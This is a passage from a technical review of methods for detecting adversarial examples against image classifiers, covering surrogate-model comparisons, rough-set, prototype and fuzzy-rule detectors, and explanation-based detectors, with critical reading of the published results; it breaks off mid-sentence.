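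The ranking also depended on the classifier. When the researchers replaced their MNIST network with the larger architecture they used for Fashion-MNIST, all three surrogate tests caught more than 98% of attacks, while PixelDefend fell to 80%. The best detector for prediction deviation was then a single nearest-neighbour surrogate on raw pixels, which caught 98.47% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3.34%. It needs only labels from the classifier, so this is the best result for a defender in the clinic's position. But MNIST is the easiest of the three datasets, and if 1 image in 10,000 were adversarial, even this detector would raise about 340 false alarms for each attack it caught.

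Comparing the two models' labels gives little warning of failed attacks. Of the failed attacks on the original MNIST network, prediction deviation flagged only 6.69%, because both models usually still gave the correct label. MagNet flagged 99.5%. Failed attacks do no harm themselves, but detecting them could alert a defender to an attacker who is still experimenting.

### The best surrogates were not the readable ones

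These are the surrogates that Feldsar and colleagues selected for each test:

| Dataset | Prediction deviation | Distance deviation | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours and logistic regression, on pixels | Tree, nearest neighbours and SVM, on pixels | Tree and SVM, on activations |
| Fashion-MNIST | Nearest neighbours and SVM, on pixels | Naive Bayes and SVM, on activations | Logistic regression and SVM, on activations |
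| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours and SVM, on activations | Logistic regression and SVM, on activations | Logistic regression and SVM, on activations |

An SVM appears in eight of the nine ensembles and a decision tree in only two. In the MNIST ensemble for confidence drop, the tree by itself caught 26.77% of attacks, and adding it to the SVM improved detection only slightly. This is because a tree assigns every image, however unusual, to a leaf and uses that leaf's probabilities as its confidence. If all the training images in a leaf had the same label, the tree is 100% confident about any adversarial image that reaches it.

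The tree was hardly more useful for distance deviation. If the classifier is certain of a class to which the surrogate gives probability $q$, the distance is $2(1-q)$. The tree's threshold on MNIST was 1.9366, so when the classifier is certain, the tree would flag a digit only if it gave the classifier's label a probability below 3.2%. The threshold had to be that high because a tree over pixels disagrees strongly with the network even on some ordinary digits. About 5% of clean training digits exceeded the threshold.

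The other models explain less than a small decision tree would. A nearest-neighbour surrogate can show the training images behind its answer, which helps somewhat, but it doesn't give a rule. An SVM may compare the image with many stored examples. Logistic regression has readable weights only if its inputs are meaningful, and here they were often principal components of a network's activations.

On CIFAR-10, surrogates that took pixels or edge histograms as input were too inaccurate, so Feldsar and colleagues used only surrogates that took the network's activations. These imitated little more than the network's last layer. The clinic could not build them for a rented classifier, so the favourable results on colour photographs are not direct evidence about detection without access to the classifier's internals.

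Using activations also makes it easier for an attack to transfer to the surrogate, as with ERIC's filter-based rules. On CIFAR-10, prediction deviation caught only 20% of PGD images at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 23% at 0.3, so the surrogates usually gave the same wrong label as the network. Distance deviation and confidence drop caught all the PGD images at both values, probably because the surrogates were much less confident than the network in the wrong label.

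The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. Prediction deviation worked best with raw pixels, then edge histograms, and was clearly worse with activations for most surrogates. A surrogate's accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to how well it detected adversarial examples. SVMs on activations were usually the best detectors, although other surrogates imitated the network more accurately. A defender therefore needs adversarial examples as well as clean images to choose a surrogate well.

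### Large perturbations and known attacks

The CIFAR-10 results are probably better than they would be in practice, partly because the experiments used large perturbations. Budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 allow changes of about 26, 51 and 77 brightness levels out of 255, compared with the usual budget of 8. A person would often notice changes at the upper end of this range.

Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool made far smaller changes, and the ranking of the detectors is very different for these two attacks. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

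| Detector | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction deviation | 83.6 | 83.0 | 56.2 |
| Distance deviation | 68.5 | 68.4 | 100.0 |
| Confidence drop | 53.5 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
| Prediction deviation with confidence drop | 84.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Feature squeezing | 96.1 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| MagNet | 82.4 | 79.8 | 99.9 |

Feature squeezing had the worst average on CIFAR-10 but detected the two faintest attacks best. Feldsar and colleagues didn't test FGSM, BIM or PGD at the usual budget, so it isn't clear which of these results better predicts how well feature squeezing would detect them.

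The defender also had the advantage of knowing the attacks. The surrogates learned only from the network's predictions on clean images, but the researchers chose the ensemble using examples from all 23 attack settings. They call the result an upper bound on what a defender could achieve. They also tried choosing the ensemble using one type of attack at a time. On CIFAR-10, all three tests then had trouble detecting BIM and PGD when the tuning images came from Carlini-Wagner, JSMA, DeepFool or FGSM. On MNIST, distance deviation's false positive rate rose to 9.21% when they came from Carlini-Wagner or FGSM.

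Using no tuning attacks was often safer than using the wrong ones. Without them, Feldsar and colleagues defaulted to a single SVM surrogate. It did about as well as the tuned ensembles on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the value of $h$ for confidence drop fell from 89.24 to 83.66. Some rival detectors depended even more on the tuning attack. Feature squeezing's score on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5.10 to 66.68, and MagNet caught either all or none of the BIM images on Fashion-MNIST.

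### An attacker who imitates the surrogate

Feldsar and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who had full access to the network and knew which surrogates the defender used and their training settings, but didn't have the surrogates themselves or their training data. The attacker trained copies on similar datasets, EMNIST in place of MNIST and STL-10 in place of CIFAR-10, and looked for images that fooled the network and evaded detection by the copies.

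The search used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate images around and draws them towards the best ones found so far. It needs no gradients, so it also works on trees and nearest-neighbour models. Against distance deviation with $n$ surrogates, the attacker tried to maximise

$$\big|F_y(x)-F_y(x')\big| + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\|F(x)-g_j(x)\|_1-\|F(x')-g_j(x')\|_1\Big)$$

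The part before the plus sign rewards a change in the network's confidence in the correct class $y$. The sum rewards bringing the network's and the surrogates' probabilities closer together. The attacker used the same formula against prediction deviation. Against confidence drop, the sum instead rewarded higher confidence from the surrogates.

The researchers then tested the resulting images on the defender's real detector:

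| Test the attacker tried to evade | MNIST queries | MNIST detection rate | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | | 174 | |
| Prediction deviation | 425 | 74.26% | 2,568 | 69.30% |
| Distance deviation | 1,181 | 16.83% | 439 | 51.48% |
| Confidence drop | 10,000 | 89.11% | 2,156 | 72.27% |

Distance deviation did badly because its thresholds were loose, averaging 0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the surrogate gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the labels differ but the distance is only 0.4, below both averages. Prediction deviation caught 80.19% of the same MNIST images and 78.22% of the same CIFAR-10 images. A defender could run both tests, but an attacker who expected this could try to evade both.

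Confidence drop resisted an attack designed to evade it on MNIST, where it had detected 89.12% of ordinary attacks. It was hard to raise the confidence of every surrogate at once. On the adversarial digits, the least confident surrogate averaged 40.96%, far below the average threshold of 99.97%. However, the attack used an average of 10,000.08 queries, which suggests that nearly every search reached a query limit without evading even the attacker's own copy of the detector. If so, the result shows that this search failed, but a better one might succeed.

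A better search would probably do more damage. The particle swarm was a crude attack, since its adaptive images on CIFAR-10 had average $L_2$ changes of about 1.5, more than ten times HopSkipJump's median after 20,000 queries. Two of the surrogates in the CIFAR-10 ensembles, logistic regression and the SVM, also have gradients that an attacker could use directly. Feldsar and colleagues acknowledge that modified gradient attacks could also work on the models without gradients. Each test used only about 100 images.

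The defender could also fairly easily lose the advantage of a secret surrogate. Training a logistic regression model or an SVM again on the same data with the same settings gives an almost identical model, and a nearest-neighbour model is little more than its training data. Keeping the surrogate secret therefore depends mainly on keeping its training images secret. A clinic that trained its surrogate on a public collection of skin photographs would have little protection.

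Even an attacker without those images could try to fool a range of plausible surrogates at once. Goodfellow describes an experiment in which researchers designed each adversarial image to fool four ImageNet networks together, then tested it on a fifth, which labelled at most 6% of the images correctly. Getting a network and an unseen tree to give the same wrong label would probably be harder, because all five models in the experiment were neural networks and they didn't have to agree on a wrong label.

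### A successor that gives up readability

*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Classification Difference of a Robust Surrogate Model* (2023) keeps the comparison but replaces the simple surrogates with a second convolutional network, chosen for its robustness to attack. The paper reports that such networks have modest resistance to adversarial examples made for other networks, usually even when the attack is unseen. The detector is therefore intended to work without advance knowledge of the attack.

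A robust network should be harder to fool into giving the same wrong label than a surrogate that reads the classifier's own activations. It can also take pixels as input, so the defender doesn't need the vendor's activations for colour photographs. But robust networks are usually less accurate on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was 7.9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version, so the two must disagree on at least 7.9% of clean images. A detector that compared only their labels would wrongly flag all of those images. The defender would also have two opaque models to explain instead of one.

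No other team seems to have published a replication of Feldsar's results. The most useful replication would train surrogates on pixels or on features from an open network, use colour photographs with perturbations of at most 8 brightness levels, and count how often each surrogate gives the same wrong label as the classifier.

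## Rough-set, prototype and fuzzy-rule models as detectors

Decision trees did little for the detectors that Feldsar and colleagues built, but they aren't the only models that people can read. Researchers have also built detectors from rough sets, which group records that match on a few chosen attributes; from prototypes, which are typical training images of each class; and from fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. These designs treat the classifier differently:

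| Design | Relation to the classifier | What raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rough sets | Imitates it | The classifier's labels no longer fit those of similar records |
| Prototypes | Replaces it | An image's similarity score falls well below the recent average |
| Fuzzy rules | Ignores it and judges the input | An image's features match rules learned from attacked images |

### Reducts and neighbourhoods

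The rough-set method first sorts each attribute's values into a few bins, so that records can match exactly. It then looks for reducts. A reduct is a set of attributes that is enough to determine the classifier's label, and that stops being enough if any attribute is removed. Suppose the clinic's classifier worked from three recorded features of a lesion instead of a photograph:

| Lesion | Size | Border | Colour | Classifier's label |
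|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Ragged | Mixed | Melanoma |
| 2 | Large | Smooth | Even | Mole |
| 3 | Small | Ragged | Mixed | Mole |
| 4 | Small | Smooth | Even | Mole |

Size and border together determine the label, and so do size and colour. Border and colour don't, because lesions 1 and 3 match on both but have different labels. The table therefore has two reducts.

The neighbourhood of a new record contains every reference record that matches it on at least one reduct. A new lesion that is large, ragged and mixed matches lesion 1 on both reducts, so its neighbourhood contains only lesion 1. Suppose an attacker changes the recorded colour to "even" and the classifier labels the lesion a mole. The record still matches lesion 1 on size and border, but it now also matches lesion 2 on size and colour. Its neighbourhood then contains a melanoma and a mole, so the share of neighbours whose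 label matches the classifier's falls from all to half.

In the full method, a reduct only has to preserve nearly all the information about the label, and the surrogate combines 2,500 of them. Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data*, accept a surrogate only if Cohen's kappa between its labels and the classifier's exceeds 0.9. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

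$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the fidelity and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.9 requires 91% fidelity with ten equally common classes, where $p_e$ is 0.1, and 95% with two, where $p_e$ is 0.5. Boutay and colleagues' rules for CIFAR-10 had 77% fidelity, or a kappa of about 0.74, so they would fail this test.

### Eight diagnostic attributes

After finding a neighbourhood, the method computes eight numbers for each record. In the table, "target" means the true label and "approximation" means the surrogate's prediction.

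| Diagnostic attribute | What it measures | Needs the new record's true label? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood size | Share of reference records in the neighbourhood | No |
| Uncertainty | How evenly the surrogate spreads its probability over the classes | No |
| Prediction consistency with targets | Share of neighbours whose true label equals the classifier's label for the new record | No |
| Target consistency with targets | Share of neighbours whose true label equals the new record's true label | Yes |
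| Target consistency with approximations | Share of neighbours to which the surrogate gives the new record's true label | Yes |
| Inconsistency of targets and approximations | How little probability the surrogate gives to the neighbours' true labels | No |
| Diversity of targets | How the mix of true labels among the neighbours compares with the overall mix | No |
| Diversity of approximations | The same comparison for the surrogate's predictions | No |

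Uncertainty is the entropy of the surrogate's probabilities, divided by the maximum for that number of classes. In the lesion example, uncertainty rises from 0 to 1 if each reduct votes for the label of the lesion it matched.

The neighbours' true labels come from the reference data, which in these studies is the classifier's training set. The clinic doesn't have the vendor's training set, but it could use its own past cases with confirmed diagnoses. The new record's true label is a bigger problem, because the clinic doesn't know it and is using the classifier to predict it.

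### The three rough-set studies

Biczyk and Wawrowski first tested whether attacks change these attributes. They trained logistic regression, an SVM and XGBoost on each of 22 public tabular datasets, then attacked the models with HopSkipJump, ZOO and PermuteAttack. PermuteAttack is a genetic algorithm that swaps feature values while keeping them within a plausible range. They compared each attribute's distribution before and after the attack using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

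The test found a significant difference in 79% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the attack. Uncertainty differed most often, in 95% of comparisons, and the inconsistency of targets and approximations differed least often, in 61%. A second test, the Wilcoxon, found differences in about 95% of comparisons for each attack, but it pairs every altered record with its original, which a defender doesn't have. The study didn't compare one clean batch with another, so neither result gives a false positive rate.

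In *Detecting and Isolating Adversarial Attacks Using Characteristics of the Surrogate Model Framework*, Biczyk and Wawrowski (2023) took the next step and trained two detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, on the attributes. They used the same datasets, models and attacks. The detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacked cases caught and the share of clean cases accepted) of 0.90 to 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5. Naming the attack was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 0.66 to 0.80 for four possible answers (three attacks or none), where guessing would give 0.25.

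Wawrowski and colleagues added a simple neural network to the models under attack and raised the number of attacks to seven, including FGSM, BIM and PGD. The detectors' balanced accuracy was 0.94 to 0.97 for detecting attacks, but only 0.50 to 0.65 for naming the attack, a task with eight possible answers. The detectors most often confused BIM with PGD.

One of the seven "attacks" was random noise. These detectors therefore learn to flag noise, unlike LID.

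### Batches and missing labels

The method computes eight attributes for each record, but the detectors receive only summaries of the whole dataset. Their 59 inputs are seven statistics for each attribute, such as the mean, median and range, plus the number of records, the number of classes and the classifier's balanced accuracy. An alarm therefore means that something is wrong with the batch, as with the two-sample test of Grosse and colleagues.

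The researchers attacked the whole test portion of each dataset. In the 2025 study, the classifiers' own balanced accuracy typically fell by about 0.7. A single altered record would be much harder to notice. If an attack lowers one record's prediction consistency from 0.9 to 0.1, the mean over 1,000 records falls by only 0.0008.

The results also depend on true labels. The most important input was the classifier's balanced accuracy on the batch, which nobody can calculate without those labels. A detector that has this number hardly needs a surrogate, because a sudden, large drop in accuracy is obvious. Wawrowski and colleagues recognized part of this problem and retrained the detectors without balanced accuracy, but they describe removing only that input. The two attributes that use the new records' true labels presumably stayed in, and one of them, target consistency with approximations,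 had ranked close behind balanced accuracy in importance.

These results do not use balanced accuracy as an input. The false positive rates are approximate because they follow from the published balanced accuracy and detection rates.

| What the detector hadn't seen in training | Detector | Attacked batches caught | Clean batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the batches | XGBoost | 95% | 7% |
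| | Random forest | 94% | 4% |
| One dataset | XGBoost | 97% | 13% |
| | Random forest | 97% | 25% |
| One kind of classifier | XGBoost | 92% | 14% |
| | Random forest | 94% | 8% |
| One attack | XGBoost | 97% | Apparently not tested |
| | Random forest | 96% | Apparently not tested |

The test on a new dataset is closest to the clinic's situation, and in that test the random forest flagged a quarter of clean batches. The test on unseen attacks probably contained no clean batches. Its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was exactly 1.00 with no variation, and its balanced accuracy equalled its detection rate, as happens when every batch has been attacked. It shows that the detectors recognise unfamiliar attacks, but not that they avoid flagging clean batches. Some of the attacks were also similar to ones used in training, since a detector trained without BIM was still trained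 on PGD.

Detection was fairly accurate even for faint attacks. With FGSM budgets from 0 to 0.2, the random forest's balanced accuracy was 0.95 whether or not it received the classifier's accuracy as an input. XGBoost's was 0.98 with that input and 0.90 without it.

The most useful result for the clinic may be a rule that Wawrowski and colleagues extracted from the experiments:

> IF uncertainty < 0.23 AND prediction consistency < 0.35 THEN attack

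The rule applies when the surrogate is confident about a record but most of the record's neighbours contradict the classifier. The clinic could check both conditions for a single new patient without knowing the record's true label. But the study doesn't report how often the rule catches an attack or raises a false alarm.

The tests used no photographs. The most image-like data were sets of handwritten digits, such as semeion, which has 1,593 digits of 256 pixels each, and optdigits, which describes each digit on a coarse grid. The published results are averages, so they don't show how well the method did on these two datasets. Even good results on them would be weak evidence that it works on photographs, because a reduct needs attributes with a fixed meaning, which pixels lack.

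Wawrowski and colleagues' comparison with random forests supports one part of the design, the use of reducts to define neighbours. Forests can also define neighbours, by counting how often two records reach the same leaf. But the forest neighbourhoods contained a median of 72% of the dataset, which is too much to reveal a lot about a single record, whereas those from reducts contained a median of 3.4%.

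### Prototypes in place of the classifier

Soares, Angelov and Suri, in *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, don't try to explain an existing classifier. Their model, Sim-DNN, does the classifying itself. It takes features from VGG-16 and stores a set of representative training images for each class. A new image's similarity to a prototype $\pi_j$ is

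$$S_j = \frac{1}{1 + \|x - \pi_j\|^2 / \|\sigma_j\|^2}$$

where $x$ and $\pi_j$ are lists of features and $\sigma_j$ sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 at a distance of one $\sigma_j$ and 0.2 at two. Sim-DNN divides each similarity by the sum of all of them to get a score $\lambda$, and keeps a running mean $\bar\mu$ of the scores. The alarm is a single rule:

> IF λ < μ̄ − mσ THEN possible attack, ELSE assign the label with the highest score

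With a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.05 and $m = 3$, the model would flag any image that scores below 0.15. This decision is easier to inspect than most because a person can look at the nearest prototype and see how far the score fell. However, the distances still depend on VGG-16's features, which are hard to interpret.

The tests used ImageNet photographs chosen because they are easy to attack. These are Sim-DNN's published "detection" figures:

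| Input | Weakest setting | Middle setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 71.2% | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 66.1% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| DDN, 20, 40, 60 iterations | 73.2% | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| No attack | 89.9% | | |

DDN is an iterative attack that searches for a small $L_2$ change. Sim-DNN did better as the attacks got stronger, because a larger change moves an image further from the prototypes.

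The paper's formula defines "detection" as the share of all decisions that are correct, so these figures are not detection rates and the false positive rate is unknown. The comparison is also misleading because the rival networks in the main table have no detector or other defence, and their scores of 0% under PGD seem to be ordinary classification accuracy. Even so, one undefended network, MnasNet, scored 78.1% under DDN, higher than Sim-DNN at 20 and 40 iterations. Soares and colleagues also compared Sim-DNN with networks protected by two existing defences. Sim-DNN did better under every attack, though only slightly in one case (73.2% against 72.6% for a protected DenseNet under 20-iteration DDN).

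Sim-DNN did much worse in later tests, which two of its three creators helped to run. It scored only 21% to 35% against DeepFool, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA on four image datasets, probably because its rule flags images with unusually low scores. An attack that moves an image's features close to a prototype of the wrong class gives the image a high score, so the model accepts it.

Prototypes can also work as a detector alongside the classifier. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) describes a rule that finds the nearest prototype in each of many random subspaces of a network's features and counts its label as a vote. The rule flags the image if the most common label gets less than a share $\alpha$ of the votes. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the most common label is "mole" with 58 of 100 votes, the image is flagged. The paper lists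 simplicity and the lack of a usable gradient among the rule's advantages. But only the vendor, not the clinic, could use this detector, because the votes come from the network's inner layers.

### Fuzzy rules that judge the input

An ordinary set either contains something or doesn't. In a fuzzy set, membership runs from 0 to 1, so an image might belong to "medium" with a degree of 0.3 and to "very noisy" with a degree of 0.7. Li, Angelov and Suri, in *Fuzzy Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, use such sets to decide whether someone has altered an image. Their detector never consults the classifier it protects. It works as follows:

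1. Pass the images through EfficientNetV2-XL, a network already trained on ImageNet, to get their features.
2. Measure the difference between the features of clean and attacked images, and express it as degrees of membership.
3. Apply rules of the form "IF feature 1 is around this value AND feature 2 is around that value … THEN this prediction". "Around" means within a distance that the detector learns.
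4. Combine the rules' predictions $P_i$, weighted by their degrees of membership $\mu(P_i)$:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i \mu(P_i)\,P_i}{\sum_i \mu(P_i)}$$

If one rule predicts 0.2 with a weight of 0.25 and another predicts 0.9 with a weight of 0.75, the result is 0.725, which is closer to 1 (an attack) than to 0.

On CIFAR-10, the best version was 87.2% accurate on FGSM, 84.8% on PGD and 84.1% on SSAH, which hides its changes in the image's fine detail. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point when the test attack differed from the training attack.

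*Adversarial Attack Detection via Fuzzy Predictions*, by Li, Angelov and Suri, later added a way of choosing better rules and tested the detector against seven attacks on four datasets. Accuracy was 82% to 91% when the detector had trained on the same attack, but fell to 73.4% when both the attack and the dataset changed. The best of the other detectors in that harder experiment, an adversarial autoencoder, reached 66.7%. The experiment left out the strongest competing detector on known attacks, which measures how central an image's features are.

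In tests on unseen attacks and datasets, the fuzzy rules raised the detector's accuracy from 61.6% to 69.3%, and adding the improved selection raised it to 73.4%. The detector worked best with about 35 rules. Each condition refers to a value in EfficientNetV2-XL's feature maps, so even with so few rules, a doctor could understand "very noisy" but not the reasons for it.

There is a more serious problem in step 2. The later paper defines the difference as

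$$L_F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(F_a - F_c)^2$$

where $F_a$ and $F_c$ are the features of the attacked and the clean image. A defender has only the image that arrived. With both versions, there would be no need for fuzzy rules, because any difference would prove that someone had changed the image. The rules themselves could perhaps run on one image's features, and the earlier paper's pseudocode applies its prediction step to $F_a$ alone. Neither paper explains how to replace the missing clean image in use, so it isn't clear that the published accuracy is achievable in practice.

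The false positive rate is also uncertain. Both papers report a separate figure for clean images, but they define it as true positives divided by all correct decisions, which isn't the share of clean images accepted. If the first paper's 90.2% for CIFAR-10 is in fact that share, the detector flags 9.8% of clean images. Assuming it catches 87.2% of FGSM images and 1 image in 10,000 is adversarial, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each FGSM image it caught.

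### Fuzzy rules inside the classifier

Fuzzy rules could also make the classifier itself harder to fool. Shankar and colleagues tested this by replacing the final layer of three networks with 20 fuzzy rules learned during training. They kept the earlier layers because the number of input combinations in a fuzzy system grows too fast for it to handle pixels directly. With three levels per input, ten inputs already allow 59,049 combinations.

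These are the accuracies under PGD, in percent:

| Dataset and budget | ConvNet | With rules | VGG | With rules | ResNet18 | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 34.4 | 40.6 | 25.9 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 |

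Shankar and colleagues conclude that the rules help ResNet18 and often hurt VGG. However, ResNet18 improved clearly only on the two greyscale datasets, and the rules changed little for any network on colour photographs.

Even these differences are doubtful, because two ordinary networks kept about 98% accuracy under attack on MNIST, which suggests the attacks were weak. Each PGD step was only $\varepsilon/35$, so a pixel needs 35 steps to move by the whole budget, and the paper doesn't give the number of steps. Small steps can't fully explain the high accuracy, because Square Attack, which doesn't use them, also left both networks above 97%. Stronger attacks could change which version looks more robust. The researchers plan to try attacks aimed at the fuzzy layer.

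### Rule-based surrogates on natural images

Nobody appears to have published a test on natural photographs of a readable rule-based model that both imitates an opaque classifier and detects adversarial examples against it. Feldsar and colleagues came close, but their best surrogates for colour photographs weren't rule-based.

*Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues, 2023) describes another detector that falls just outside this category. The detector checks a network against a random forest, using photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The forest serves as a second classifier, and the paper doesn't describe training it to imitate the network. The forest is also hard to interpret because its output combines the votes of many trees.

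A forest is much less accurate than a network on such images, so the detector raises an alarm only if the network's label is missing from the forest's $k$ most likely classes. At $k = 22$, the forest's list included the correct class for about 77% of images, which equals the accuracy of the network, a ResNet-34. FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD hardly changed the forest's figure but reduced the ResNet's accuracy to between 23% and 34%. Two other networks did almost as badly on the same images. This supports the idea that attacks that transfer easily between networks have little effect on a very different kind of model.

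The detector misses an attack when the network's wrong label is among the 22 classes on the forest's list. This would happen 22% of the time if the wrong label were unrelated to the forest's guesses, but the true figure is probably higher because wrong labels usually resemble right ones (a wolf for a fox, say). The correct class is missing from the list for about 23% of clean images. If the two models' errors were independent, the detector would flag 23% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. That rate should be somewhat lower because the models tend to make errors on the same difficult images. The defender can lower it further by increasing $k$, but each class added to the list gives the attacker another wrong label that the detector will accept.

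## Detecting attacks through changes in the explanation of a prediction

A defender can also examine why the classifier chose a label. A classifier may label a clean photograph "mole" because of the lesion's smooth edge, but label an attacked photograph of a melanoma "mole" because of faint changes spread over the whole image. The explanation for the attacked image should then look unlike those for real moles. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) connects this idea to Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust, or fragile, features. Attacks mostly change these features, so the label of an attacked image should depend more heavily on them.

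The best-known detectors of this kind use attributions, which are estimates of how much each pixel or neuron contributed to the label.

### SHAP signatures

Fidel and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. If $v(S)$ is the result with only the players in $S$ taking part, the value of player $i$ among $n$ players is

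$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

This is the amount player $i$ adds, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Suppose the probability of "mole" is 0.1 with neurons A and B both off, 0.5 with only A on, 0.3 with only B on and 0.9 with both on. A adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. B's is 0.3, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.8.

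For a CIFAR-10 network, Fidel and colleagues estimated how much each of the 64 neurons before the output contributed to each of the ten classes. They called the resulting 640 numbers the image's signature. They trained a small neural network to separate about 19,500 clean signatures from 10,100 adversarial ones. In one example, the classifier labelled an attacked image of a car "cat", and the image's signature contained parts of both the usual car signature and the usual cat signature.

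The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. It hardly changed (0.965 and 0.973) when the researchers left one attack at a time out of the training set. However, they counted versions of the same attack with different norms as separate attacks, so a detector tested on one version of PGD could have trained on another.

It's also unclear how much the explanation contributes to detection. All 640 numbers are computed from the same 64 activations, so a detector trained directly on the activations would have at least as much information. Fidel and colleagues don't report that comparison. The clinic can't use either detector, because both need activations.

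### The spread of leave-one-out attributions

A simpler attribution needs only scores. The defender replaces one pixel value with zero, queries the classifier again and records how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ set to zero. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) noticed that these attributions were more spread out for adversarial images. They measured the spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and flagged images for which it was large.

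The softmax explains part of this effect. A small change in a logit changes the probability $p$ of its class in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. The same pixel can look 250 times more influential at the first probability than at the second. A large spread may therefore mean only that the image is close to a class boundary, and an attacker can avoid a large spread by making the classifier more confident in the wrong label. Yang and colleagues confirm that the simple version fails when the attacker varies the confidence.

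Their full method, ML-LOO, also computes attributions for neurons in the middle layers, where they found signs of uncertainty even when the final prediction was confident. A logistic regression combines the spreads. The researchers trained it on adversarial images of mixed confidence and compared it with the LID and Mahalanobis detectors. These are the detection rates for a CIFAR-10 ResNet at a 5% false positive rate, in percent:

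| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | 6 | 14 | 42 |
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 43 | 90 | 94 |
| PGD, mixed confidence | 36 | 45 | 77 |
| PGD, low confidence | 7 | 4 | 23 |
| PGD, high confidence | 67 | 89 | 98 |

ML-LOO was the best of the three in every row, but it still missed more than three quarters of the low-confidence attacks. When trained only on Carlini-Wagner images, ML-LOO caught 97% of Boundary Attack images and 96% of DeepFool images, but 48% of PGD images and 14% of FGSM images.

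The clinic could use the simple version if the vendor returned scores, but each CIFAR-10 image would take 3,073 queries, or about 3 million queries a day if the clinic checked 1,000 images a day. The simple version would hardly work with labels alone, because each attribution would be 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. The interquartile range would then be zero unless at least a quarter of the single-value changes flipped the label.

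### Concepts in place of pixels

People don't usually explain a picture pixel by pixel. Li, Tan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Adversarial Example Detection via High-Level Concept Activation Vector*, an undated preprint, use visual concepts such as a minibus's wheels. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut clean images of a class into patches, and group similar patches into concepts.
2. For each concept $C$, train a linear classifier to separate the activations of its patches from those of random images. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary is the concept vector $v_C$.
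3. For a new image, measure how fast the score of the predicted class $k$ rises as the activations $f(x)$ move in that direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

4. Give these sensitivities to a linear classifier that labels the image clean or adversarial.

Here $h_k$ is the part of the network between the chosen layer and the score for class $k$. The method therefore needs both activations and gradients.

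The tests covered 100 ImageNet classes, three networks and eight attacks, with 800 clean and 800 adversarial images for each class and network. Average accuracy was 97.9% for GoogLeNet, 95.6% for Inception-v3 and 98.0% for ResNet34, and the lowest for any single class was 88.1%. The average detection rates were 95.8%, 91.1% and 96.1%, respectively. Because half the images were clean, these figures imply a false positive rate of about zero.

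This result is suspiciously good, and the experiment's design may explain it. The experiment seems to group attacked images by their true class. An attacked image of a banana would then go to the banana detector, which would measure how banana concepts affect the score for some other class. For a clean image of a banana, it would measure their effect on the score for "banana". The detector could separate attacked from clean images just by detecting whether the network had predicted "banana". A defender doesn't know the true class and would have to choose the detector based on the network's label, which is a harder test. Li and colleagues also trained and tested on the same eight attacks.

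### A setting that changed the result

AmI, short for "Attacks Meet Interpretability", is a 2018 detector for face recognition. It finds the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them, weakens the others and checks whether the label changes. A change suggests that the original label depended on something other than facial features. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-tested it and found that its performance depended heavily on one setting, $\beta$. AmI changes the value $v$ of each strengthened neuron to

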